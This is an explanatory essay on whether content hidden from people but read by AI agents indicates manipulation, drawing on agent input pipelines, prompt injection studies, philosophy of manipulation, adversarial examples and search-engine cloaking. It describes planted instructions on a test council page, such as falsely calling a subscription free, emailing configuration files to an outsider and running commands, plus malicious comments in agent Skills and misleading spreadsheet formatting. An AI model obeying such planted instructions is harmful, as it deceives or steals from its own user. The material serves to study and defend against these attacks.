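# Is content hidden from people but read by AI agents a sound test for manipulation?

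## How people and AI agents read the same page

A web page, email or document can contain text that an AI agent reads but a person never sees. An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task, such as comparing prices or answering email, and lets the model open pages, press buttons and use other tools to do it. The agent's user usually sees only the answer. The perceptual gap is the difference between what a person perceives in a page and what an agent receives from it.

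Warnings about attacks on agents often focus on content that agents read but people can't see. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help article for people who let the company's Claude model work in their browser, describes the biggest risk as malicious instructions "hidden in web content". In a piece on its defences, Anthropic gives the example of an email from a supposed vendor with instructions in white text, "invisible to you but processed by the agent". Generalizing from such examples gives the visibility criterion, the rule that content is manipulative if it is hidden from people and read by an AI agent. Testing this rule requires some account of what manipulation is and some knowledge of how web pages are processed, because people and agents read the same page through different software.

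### One address, several versions

When a browser requests a page, the server sends HTTP headers followed by a body. The headers are short labelled lines that give the browser information such as the file type and how long to keep a copy. The body is usually HTML, a source text with tags that mark headings, links, images and paragraphs. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements called the DOM, applies CSS rules that set size, colour, position and visibility, and paints the result. This painted page, called the rendered view, is normally all that a sighted person sees.

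The browser builds an accessibility tree from the same elements. This is a structured list of headings, links, buttons and form fields for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The tree is much shorter than the source. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a parcel's weight took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. Other software can make two more versions of the page, a screenshot of the rendered view and plain text extracted by stripping out the tags.

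The agent's designer chooses which version of the page reaches the model. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guide for web developers, Kulikowski and More list screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree as the main inputs, and say that modern agents combine them. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sorted well-known agents by their main input. The computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI work from screenshots, as does the open-source Skyvern. Browser Use parses the HTML, and the browsing component of Microsoft's AutoGen uses the accessibility tree.

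Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, noted that Anthropic's web fetch tool for programmers extracts a page's text. Mintlify's *What is Playwright MCP?* describes a connector that gives models the accessibility tree but no pixels. OpenAI's Atlas browser, since retired, relied on labels written for screen readers, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page.

One agent can also switch between versions of a page during a task. In *Claude in Chrome*, a study of the beta release, the security firm Zenity Labs found separate tools for fetching a page's accessibility tree, its text and a screenshot. None of these inputs includes the HTTP headers. A model gets those only if a program passes along the server's raw response. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) used the raw response as one of four page formats they gave to models in their experiments for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*.

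Agents that work from screenshots see roughly what a person sees, but agents that parse HTML can also read content that isn't displayed, which can be hidden for innocent reasons. For example, Kang and colleagues built a test page with a button that appears only when the mouse pointer passes over its panel. A program reading the source can find that button without moving a pointer. Designers also have a reason to give agents the HTML. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that more capable models completed more web tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker models often did worse. If that pattern holds, the gap between what people and agents see may well widen as models improve.

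### Where hidden text sits

A carrier is the place in a page or file that holds hidden text. Some carriers exist for other purposes. Alt text, which describes images, and ARIA labels, which name buttons and other controls, mainly serve screen readers. Metadata and JSON-LD, a format for structured facts about a page, serve search engines and link previews. Other carriers are ordinary text hidden by styling, or invisible Unicode characters, which are valid but have no printed shape.

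| Carrier | People who perceive it | Agents that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the source | Nobody, short of opening the source | Those given raw HTML or raw Markdown |
| Elements that CSS switches off | Nobody in the normal view | Those given raw HTML, or text from an extractor that ignores CSS |
| Zero-size or off-screen elements | Often screen-reader users, unless the author also hides the text from them | Those given raw HTML or extracted text, and often the accessibility tree |
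| Text in the background colour | Screen-reader users, and anyone who selects the text | Nearly all except those limited to screenshots |
| Alt text and ARIA labels | Screen-reader users | Those given raw HTML or the accessibility tree |
| Metadata and JSON-LD | Nobody on the page itself, though some of it appears in browser tabs and search results | Those given raw HTML |
| HTTP headers | Nobody, short of developer tools | Those given the server's raw response |
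| Invisible Unicode characters | Practically nobody | Most that work from text, unless software strips the characters |

"Nobody" here means nobody reading the page in the ordinary way, since anyone who opens the page source can find nearly all of the hidden content. The line between visible and hidden is also less sharp than the table makes it look. Khodayari and colleagues needed a cutoff to classify the instructions they found on the web, so they counted text as non-visible when its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. A common mid-grey on white has a contrast of about 4.48 to 1, so it counts as non-visible even though most people can read it easily.

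Even characters with no visible shape behave differently across file formats and viewers. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a trial of 130 such characters. Every web platform in the trial preserved all 130. In a PDF, only 20 stayed both invisible and recoverable, and how many of those could be recovered depended on the viewer. Chrome recovered 19, Acrobat Reader 6 and Firefox none.

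### A page about bins

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Adrian Saxton (2026) put most of these carriers on one page, a fake council notice about bin collections that he published in September. A visitor could read that the annual subscription cost £52, with £40 for a second bin, and that collections ran on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south.

Saxton had also planted six instructions for any AI system that read the page. Five were hidden from view, one each in an HTML comment, a block that CSS switched off, white text on a white background, an image's alt text, and a one-pixel element that he also marked as hidden from screen readers. The sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. Together, the instructions called for the AI to say falsely that the subscription was free, email Saxton's configuration files to an outsider, start a second agent, run a command,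 and create a file and a task.

He then asked his home system about the bins by three routes, one of which used a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. The text extractor that fed the model kept the HTML's text nodes (the words between tags) and ignored the CSS. The instructions in the comment and the alt text never reached the model, because a comment is not a text node and alt text is an attribute of the image tag. The other four arrived as ordinary text, with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days. On all three routes, the system gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted, and acted on none of them.

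A test of one page with one household's set-up can't show how often agents obey such text, but it does show the mechanism. Three of the four instructions were hidden. The fourth was the open note, which looked just like the others in the extracted text. A model working from that text cannot apply the visibility criterion, because extraction removed the CSS and, with it, the information about what a person can see.

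The number of instructions an agent receives depends on how it reads the page. The raw HTML contains all six. Under browsers' usual rules, the accessibility tree would contain three (the white text, the alt text and the open note), because browsers leave out comments, switched-off blocks and anything marked as hidden from screen readers. A screenshot would show only the open note. A blind visitor using a screen reader would hear the same three instructions that the tree contains, so the white text and the alt text are hidden from sighted visitors but not from all people.

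Saxton's extractor discarded comments, but some other systems pass them to the agent. *When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines Skills, which are files of instructions that tell an agent how to use its tools. People often read a Skill in its formatted view, which hides comments, while the agent receives the raw file. The researchers added a malicious comment to an otherwise normal Skill and asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. Both proposed actions from the comment, such as inspecting the machine's environment variables, and both stopped doing so when a system prompt told them to distrust Skills. With one task and two models, the study shows only that a hidden comment can influence an agent, but that is enough to establish that the risk from a comment depends on the system reading it.

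### The same gap in documents

The evidence on uploaded files is better. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built 25 kinds of PDF in which the extracted text can differ from the visible page, and tested them on seven commercial services. Every service was exposed to at least 12 of the 25, and the worst to 21. The software that converted the file to text for the model mattered most. Nominally the same model could receive different versions of one PDF through an API and through a chat window. In one web chat product, the hidden text did not reach the model from short PDFs but did from longer ones, probably because the service had switched from page images to text extraction. A document could therefore pass or fail the visibility criterion depending on its length.

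In Office files, the gap between what people see and what agents read runs in both directions. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, analysed ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 19 places where at least one extractor read content that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one dropped content that a person can. The visibility criterion covers only the first kind, but an agent that never receives a visible warning can mislead its user just as badly.

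Some of Li's test files hide no text. Moving a slide's text boxes very slightly can change the order in which a model reads them without visibly changing the slide. Another file, a spreadsheet, stores a budget of 1,000,000 in a number format that displays thousands, so a person sees $1,000 while the extractor passes on 1,000,000. This mismatch misled all four chat assistants Li tested, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine trials out of ten. The file contained no instruction to the model, and an honest accountant could create the same mismatch by accident with valid formatting.

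### Prompt injection and agent traps

Most discussion of hidden text is about a narrower problem called indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in outside content so that an AI system reading it will follow it. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023, when developers were starting to connect chat models to search engines and email. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page all reach the model as one stream of text. Khodayari and colleagues point out that many applications cannot reliably separate instructions from data within that stream.

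This definition doesn't require anything to be hidden. Saxton's open note and his white text were both indirect prompt injections. Li's spreadsheet has a perceptual gap but no injection. Perceptual gaps and injections often occur together, which I suspect is why writers treat them as interchangeable, but each can occur without the other.

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, posted on SSRN, defines a trap as content "engineered specifically to misdirect or exploit an interacting AI agent" and sorts traps into six classes by the part of the agent's work they target. The perceptual gap defines one class, content injection traps, which target perception by exploiting "the divergence between machine-parsed content and human-visible rendering". This class includes text hidden with CSS or in comments or metadata, instructions encoded in image data,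 and cloaking, where a server gives machine visitors a different page.

The other five classes can do without the gap:

- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning through slanted wording, such as calling a product "the industry-standard solution" in the open.
- Cognitive state traps target memory, for instance through false statements in a document collection that the agent consults as fact.
- Behavioural control traps are explicit commands, to leak data or start an attacker's sub-agent, and a visible email can carry them.
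- Systemic traps target many agents at once, as when one signal sends them all after the same scarce resource.
- Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent's output to exploit the biases of the person supervising it, so the harmful text has to be something that person reads.

The classes overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker can hide a behavioural control trap too. Even content injection doesn't always involve a difference between what people see and what machines read. One of the paper's examples puts a command in the clickable words of a link. A safety filter that checks only the web address will miss it, but a person looking at the formatted page would see it.

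### Three strengths of the criterion

The visibility criterion can be a claim of three different strengths, and an argument against one may leave the others standing.

The test could be read as a sufficient condition, so that any content hidden from people and read by an agent is manipulative. A single harmless example refutes this reading, and an accurate image description is an obvious candidate. The test could also be read as a necessary condition, so that content is manipulative only if people cannot see it. A counterexample to this reading must be manipulation in plain view. Saxton's open note, a planted instruction that any visitor could read, is a possible counterexample.

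Both versions also need to specify which person and which pipeline they mean. Saxton planted the alt-text instruction on the bin page for the same purpose as the white text, but it never reached his model, so the criterion didn't cover it for his system. Widening the wording to "some agent could read it" would cover the instruction, but also practically every comment and image description on the web.

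The weakest version treats hiding as evidence. Write $M$ for "this content is manipulative" and $H$ for "this content is hidden from people and read by an agent". Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid H)}{P(\text{not } M \mid H)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(H \mid M)}{P(H \mid \text{not } M)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly hiding indicates manipulation, and it depends as much on how often honest authors hide content as on how often manipulators do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a piece of content being manipulative start at 1 to 1,000. If 90% of manipulative content and 30% of honest content is hidden, finding that a piece is hidden raises the odds only to 3 to 1,000. Now suppose that half of manipulative content uses one particular carrier, white text on a white background, and only one honest item in a thousand does. Finding that carrier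 raises the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. Hiding could therefore be weak evidence of manipulation in general but strong evidence when it uses certain carriers.

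## What theories of manipulation say about hidden influence

Testing any of the three readings requires an account of what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. One influential account treats hiddenness as the defining feature of manipulation, but it was developed for people who are influenced in secret. An agent that reads white text off a page is in a different position, so the account supports the visibility criterion less directly than it seems to.

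### The case for hiddenness

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In its example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out later and the team will earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay, and both count as persuasion. If she threatens their jobs instead, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. Even then, the staff understand what is happening and decide to comply. Manipulation interferes with how people decide, so that they act without fully knowing why.

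Susser and colleagues base much of their argument on two stories about a woman who loves martinis and ought not to drink. In the first, her friends parade martinis in front of her. In the second, she has planned an evening out that she agrees is a bad idea, and her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles, never learns of her friends' plan, and stays sober. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulated her, even though it moved her towards a choice that she herself considers better. In the first story, she knew the martinis were a temptation and could weigh it or fight it. In the second, her friends arranged a decision that felt like her own, which took away what Susser and colleagues call authorship.

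They therefore define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of it, or if it blocks the target from becoming conscious of it "by undermining usually reliable assumptions". The hiding must be intentional, because people expect accident and nature to shape their choices in ways they don't notice, but don't expect other people to do so deliberately. The influence must also succeed. Since success is often impossible to establish, the paper mostly discusses manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such practices usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide and often target particular individuals, but the paper treats only hiddenness as strictly necessary. Its companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*,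 defines online manipulation more narrowly, as influence that also exploits weaknesses.

### Manipulation in the open

Much of what people ordinarily call manipulation is obvious to its target. Robert Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) that peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips are rather hard not to notice. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2022) borrows an example of a guilt trip from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her how frightened her parents will be, and she feels terrible and cancels. She knows what Mike wants and how he is trying to get it. Klenk also uses a case from Moti Gorin, in which an employee openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to start drinking again, in order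 to beat her to a promotion.

Susser and colleagues had already considered both cases, and they deny that either is manipulation. They argue that Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she simply acted on a bad reason. This keeps the definition intact, but it excludes some of the most familiar uses of the word "manipulation" and puts a father's sulking in the same category as a threat to someone's job.

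Klenk's second argument doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, then influence that the target notices isn't manipulation. Suppose a car salesperson says "imagine what your colleagues would think if they see you in that car", and the buyer sees through the appeal to pride. On this theory, the salesperson didn't manipulate the buyer. Klenk objects that whether someone manipulated should depend mainly on what that person did, but the theory makes it depend on the buyer's alertness or luck. The theory would also leave victims partly at fault for failing to notice, and would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

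A defender could claim instead that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk grants that this would answer the argument, but notes that Susser and colleagues reject it. Their own notion of a manipulative practice serves nearly the same purpose, since it judges a strategy by what one should expect of it. That notion is the right one for planted text, because anyone screening web content has to judge it before knowing whether it will work. If manipulation had to succeed, the bin page would contain none, since Saxton's system followed none of the planted instructions.

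Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if he wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without caring whether it reveals to her any reasons she might have for doing so. The salesperson appeals to pride because that sells cars, and would use the same line whether or not it gave the buyer any useful information. In a later piece, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" suggests laziness, and manipulators often plan carefully.

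Klenk's account also has awkward cases. Mike believes that Janice ought to feel guilty about worrying her parents, so he might well think he is showing her a reason. Klenk counts the guilt trip as manipulation without working through this detail. He also accepts that parents who steer small children by whatever works are manipulating them. He can do so because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

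### Trickery, pressure and bypassed reason

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Noggle sorts most other accounts of manipulation into three families. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's reason. The standard example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a drink. Taken literally, this definition excludes guilt trips, flattery and nagging, because their targets still deliberate. Broadening it to cover any non-rational influence includes too much, such as dressing up for a job interview.

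The second view is that manipulation is trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does when he convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Trickery usually requires concealing something, but it counts as manipulation because it aims to produce one of these faults. This view explains lies and gaslighting well but has difficulty explaining nagging, since people can be nagged without being mistaken about anything.

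The third family of theories fits nagging better because it treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In one standard example, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, though unconvinced, takes it to keep the relationship friendly. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate, so they can accept that trickery is another.

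Two recent books try to deal with this variety. Noggle (2025) proposes that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief, a faulty emotion, or giving in against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that no definition will work, because "manipulation" is a cluster concept. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of a set of features it has and how strongly it has them. These features include a lack of transparency, exploiting psychological weaknesses, and having effects that the target doesn't want.

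### Three things that can be hidden

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to defining manipulation by hiddenness because it is too hard to say what counts as hidden. He asked whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also disclose the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because ordinary people can tell roughly why the warnings are there and how they work. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to require the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

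In that story, people can plainly see the picture on the packet, but they don't know who wanted it there or why. An influence can have hidden content, a hidden aim, or a hidden way of working, and the examples in this literature combine the three differently.

| Case | Content | Influencer's aim | Way it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertisement, as popularly imagined | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
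| Health warnings bought by the alcohol lobby | Open | Hidden | Open |
| Articles that friends post about calories | Open | Hidden | Mostly open |
| A manager's threat with a convincing fake gun | Open | Open | Hidden, since the threat is empty |
| Mike's guilt trip | Open | Open | Open |

The visibility criterion concerns only the first column, while most covertness theorists are more interested in the others. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article offers the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intentions are obvious. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if its aim is secret, even when the words are visible. So accepting that manipulation is hidden influence does not by itself give anyone a reason to look for it mainly in hidden text.

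### Hidden from the target or hidden from the user

In nearly all of these cases, the person kept unaware of the influence is also the person whose decision is being influenced. Hidden page text separates the two, because the agent reads the text and the user doesn't. Suppose an agent had obeyed two of the instructions Saxton planted, one to report that the bin subscription was free and one to email his configuration files to an outsider. Whom would the page's author have manipulated?

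The agent received the words as ordinary page text, with no sign of who had written them or that they were hidden from visitors. An agent's design may rely on the assumption that the text of a council page is what the council is telling its residents. That is usually true, and planted white text exploits the cases where it isn't. This comes close to what Susser and colleagues mean by undermining reliable assumptions.

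It is unclear whether this makes the agent a victim of manipulation. Susser and colleagues explain the harm as a loss of authorship over one's own decisions, and a language model may not have any to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia article discusses whether an algorithm can manipulate people, but not whether people can manipulate an algorithm. Klenk's definition might apply to agents more easily because it is mainly about the influencer. But it still refers to the target's reasons, and an agent shopping or answering questions for someone has few reasons except its user's.

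When the agent passes on a lie, the user is an easier case than the agent. If she signs up because the agent told her that bin collection is free, her decision was shaped by an influence she didn't know about. Susser and colleagues note in passing that people who influence the media ultimately want to influence the audience, and the agent here is in the media's position. On their definition, the page's author has manipulated the user through the agent.

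But the same would be true if the agent had taken the lie from Saxton's open note. The user reads only the answer, so the whole page is hidden from her, including the parts that any visitor could see. White text makes a difference only if she opens the page to check, because she would then see the open note but miss the white text. That difference matters somewhat, because in another formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Susser and colleagues describe covert influence as influence that people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". An open note fits the first half but arguably doesn't fit the second. How much the styling matters therefore depends on how often users check the source, and people use agents largely to avoid doing that.

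In the case of the emailed files, "manipulation" hardly describes what happened to the user. She made no decision, and nobody changed what she believed or wanted. Whoever wrote the page used her agent to steal from her. On that reading, either the agent was manipulated or nobody was, and "theft" and "intrusion" describe her loss better.

Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia article discusses a similar example from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone a police officer refers. The man seems to have manipulated both of them, though he tricked the officer and only manoeuvred the psychiatrist, and Noggle thinks philosophers still lack a good account of the difference.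 The agent is in roughly the officer's position. A user who believes the agent's false answer is worse off than the psychiatrist, who knew what was going on. A user who sees through a planted recommendation only after the agent has placed a binding order would be a closer match to the psychiatrist.

### A subliminal message and a letter to an adviser

Hidden page text only superficially resembles subliminal advertising, though writers who want to condemn it may compare the two because both involve a message that people can't see. A subliminal message is supposed to influence a person because she doesn't notice it, although it probably works much less well than most people think. Hidden page text has no effect on a person who looks at the page. It influences an AI system that reads it in full, and reaches the person, if at all, as part of an answer she reads consciously.

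A private letter to someone's adviser is a better comparison. Suppose a fund company writes to a financial adviser whose client never sees the letter. If the company states the fund's fees accurately, few people would say it had manipulated anyone. If it falsely claims that the fund has never lost money, it has deceived the adviser and, through him, the client. If it offers the adviser a secret commission for every client he signs up, it hasn't deceived him, but he is now part of a scheme against his client. The letter is hidden from the client in all three cases, but they differ in whether the letter is true and whether the company asks the adviser to work against the client.

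In some relationships, secret contact is wrong in itself. One court has compared hidden text to secretly contacting a juror, which is improper whatever the message. But it is improper because of the rules about juries, and website operators have no general duty to show a visitor's software only what they show the visitor.

The comparison overstates the agent's ability to recognize where a message came from. A human adviser can see that a letter came from a fund company, but a model may read a planted instruction as part of its own notes. This makes planted instructions more dangerous than lobbying letters, whether the text is hidden or visible.

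### The imperceptibility debate in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning had their own argument about concealment well before there were agents to browse the web. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown that someone could take an image that a classifier labelled correctly, alter its pixels very slightly, and get a wrong label, although the image typically looked unchanged to a person. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. In much of the research that followed, the attacker starts with an image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, and looks for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's error $L$:

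$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x + \delta, y)$$

$\epsilon$ limits the size of the change under some measure, such as the largest alteration to any single pixel. This limit stands in for the requirement that people shouldn't notice the change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why an attacker would accept that requirement. They adopted a broader definition that covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", whatever it looks like. Then they went through the constraints that real attackers might face and looked for a plausible case of each:

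- A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or refilm a screen, because the viewers are on his side and only need to be able to follow the fight.
- A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement.
- A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything at all.
- Someone using a recording to set off a voice assistant has to avoid arousing the suspicion of people in the room.

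Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attack that must be indistinguishable from an innocent original. Being hard to notice often helps, since it can make an attack deniable or let it run for longer, but the attackers they considered did not need it. The literature's standard example was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues observed that a vandal could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

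They also doubted that $\epsilon$ measures what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it counts as a large change by this measure. Similarly, the contrast cutoff that Khodayari and colleagues applied to web text can class grey text as hidden even when people can read it.

A secret command to a voice assistant is the case most like hidden page text. Gilmer and colleagues point out that secrecy matters there only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't reveal the command by confirming it aloud. Similarly, someone who plants an instruction in a page needs to hide it only from people who would notice and object, such as visitors to the page or the owner of a site where they posted it in a comment. If nobody is watching, they have no reason to hide it.

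Later researchers mostly accepted the point about attackers. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the small-change limit confusing unless someone ties it to a real scenario. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) claims more bluntly that errors from visible changes matter just as much and may be more common. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) sums up a similar complaint in its title, that people who attack deployed systems generally use simple tactics.

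Those who kept the limit had other reasons for it. The 2018 survey still treats small changes as useful for studying robustness, because a worn sensor can produce them without any attacker. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) deliberately covers only changes that humans can't perceive. It places visible attacks, such as printed patches, in a wider class of inputs that people and classifiers label differently. *The Attack Generator* (2019) keeps imperceptibility as a "key premise" but distinguishes several kinds, one of which concerns the output. For example, an attack on a car's vision system might produce a plausible but false traffic scene, so that an observer checking the results sees nothing odd. An agent's user who reads a fluent answer and never opens the page is in much the same position.

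Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the most useful explanation of the limit's purpose. An attacker who replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog hasn't fooled a cat classifier, because the right answer has changed too. Researchers capped the size of the change as a proxy for keeping the picture's content the same. The proxy was useful because it gave the field a precise problem, which is still largely unsolved. Rando, Zhang and colleagues find that researchers almost always drop it for language models. A model that emails private files to a stranger has gone wrong whatever its input looked like, so recognising the failure doesn't require a rule about the input's appearance. They accordingly describe prompt injection as an attack with no bound on what the attacker may write. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*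 (2025) reports that some researchers have since added limits of a different kind, requiring attack text to read naturally or to get past a filter for harmful content.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) does describe an attacker with a reason to stay unnoticed. In its scenario, the attacker posts harmless-looking images online, altered so that an AI service's safety filter will misclassify them as unsafe. When other people include the images in their requests, the service refuses those requests. The alteration has to be imperceptible so that people keep using the images. This comes close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find, although strictly the users only have to find the images unsuspicious. Hidden text in a PDF similarly depends on a person uploading the file to a chatbot, which they probably wouldn't do if the instruction were visible.

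This history is about attacks on classifiers, and an attack need not be manipulation in any philosopher's sense. But in practice, attackers hide their work when a person could catch it before it reaches the machine, so a test that looks only for hidden content will miss attackers who have no one to hide from.

### What the theories imply for the criterion

Each of the main accounts leaves room both for innocent hidden text and for manipulation in plain view.

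| Account | Hidden text that is not manipulative | Visible text that can be |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A programmer's comment, meant to influence nobody | An open note that shapes an agent's answer to a user who never sees the page |
| Bypassed reason | A fact that the user hears from the agent and weighs normally | A risk framed as 90% survival to exploit a known bias |
| Trickery | An accurate price | A false price |
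| Pressure | Text that puts no pressure on anyone | A guilt-laden plea not to cancel a subscription |
| Careless influence | A product specification added to inform buyers | A slogan chosen only because it sells |

The test fails most clearly if it treats being hidden from people as sufficient for manipulation. Even Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide an influence on somebody's decision, and much hidden text has no such purpose. Klenk points out that a patient may never notice the nurse who assists at her operation, but the nurse hasn't manipulated her.

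If the hidden-influence theory is right, a version of the necessary reading still holds, in which influence is manipulative only if it is hidden from the person whose decision it shapes. Any text on a page, whatever its colour, can be hidden in this sense from an agent's user who hasn't read it. If she reads the page and recognises how the open note is meant to influence her, then on this theory it can no longer manipulate her, though Klenk would still call its author's conduct manipulative. Applying this version requires finding out what the user knows about her agent's sources, which can't be determined from the page's styling.

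Under Klenk's account, white text can still be a clue. Text that an agent can read but its user can't doesn't show her any reasons directly. Choosing to write this way looks like indifference unless the agent is likely to pass the reasons on. Hiding has a larger role in Cohen's cluster view, where a lack of transparency would itself make an influence somewhat more manipulative. Other features would matter too, such as whether the text exploits a weakness or works against the user's wishes, and a check for hidden text doesn't measure these.

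## What search engines learned from hidden text and cloaking

Since the 1990s, search engines have dealt with text that machines read and people don't. Their operators had to turn a suspicion about hidden text into rules and enforce them on strangers' sites. This is the longest trial so far of anything like the visibility criterion, and the data on it are fairly good. Search engines differ from agents, though, and some of what worked for search depended on a person eventually seeing the page.

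### Words written for the index

A search engine's crawler fetches each page's source, and early engines ranked pages largely by the words in it. Site owners soon realized that they could rise in the results by adding words. By May 1996 the *Boston Herald* was using the term "spamdexing" for sites that loaded their pages with hundreds of irrelevant terms. These lists were ugly, so owners hid them from visitors but left them in the source for the engine to count. They matched the text to the background, shrank it, put it under an image or moved it off the edge of the screen.

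The meta keywords tag had the same weakness, though hiding it took no styling tricks. It is a line in the page's source where the author lists the page's subjects, and browsers don't display it. Honest authors filled it in as intended, while others listed popular searches or a competitor's trademarks, which led to lawsuits. Search engines eventually stopped relying on the tag. Google announced in September 2009 that its web ranking didn't use it.

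Ignoring a carrier, unlike punishing the people who abuse it, doesn't require anyone to decide which authors were manipulating. It loses little information when honest authors repeat the same content in the visible text, as they usually did with keywords. Google seems to have moved toward ignoring invisible text in general. In January 2023 the trade site Search Engine Roundtable ran the headline "Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page". Google's policy still lists hidden text as an abuse, however. This approach is harder to apply to alt text, which blind visitors need and which spammers also used.

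Cloaking gave site owners more freedom than hidden text because they could send the crawler a different page from the one visitors saw. One way for a server to recognize a crawler is by its user agent, the name a program sends with each request (Google's crawler uses Googlebot). Anyone can send a request under that name, so more careful cloakers also checked whether the request came from an IP address belonging to Google. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term "cloaking" to at least 1999 and quotes the journalist Danny Sullivan, who wrote in 2000 that cloaking was used by every major performance-based firm he knew in search engine optimization (SEO), the business of raising sites in search rankings.

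Large companies hid text from visitors too. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for using doorway pages, which are built to rank for particular searches and send visitors on to another page. BMW's doorway pages were full of search terms, and visitors' browsers went straight on to the regular site. BMW took the pages down, and Google soon let the site back in. Google objected to how the site had earned its position. That gave Google and BMW's competitors more reason to complain than it gave visitors, who had searched for a BMW and reached BMW's site.

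### Subtracting ordinary change

The obvious way to detect cloaking is to request a page twice, once as a browser and once as a crawler, and compare the copies. On its own this catches far too much, because many pages change between any two visits. A college might feature a different professor each time its homepage loads, for example. The computer scientists Baoning Wu and Brian Davison dealt with this in 2005 by fetching the crawler's copy twice, to see how much a page changes by itself. Let $N_{BC}$ be the number of words that differ between the browser's copy and a crawler's copy, and $N_{CC}$ the number that differ between the two crawler copies. The page becomes a suspect if

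$$N_{BC} - N_{CC} > t$$

for some threshold $t$. In a collection of 250,000 pages, with $t$ set at 40 words, 58% of the suspects really were serving crawlers something different, and the test caught about two thirds of the pages that did so.

The researchers then tried a stricter version on 47,170 pages that Google returned for popular searches. They fetched two copies of each page as a crawler and two as a browser, and counted the words that appeared in both crawler copies but neither browser copy, or the reverse. By this measure, about 9% of the pages used cloaking. The researchers checked 100 of these pages by hand and judged that only 33 used cloaking to manipulate search results. They judged another 35 acceptable and couldn't classify the remaining 32.

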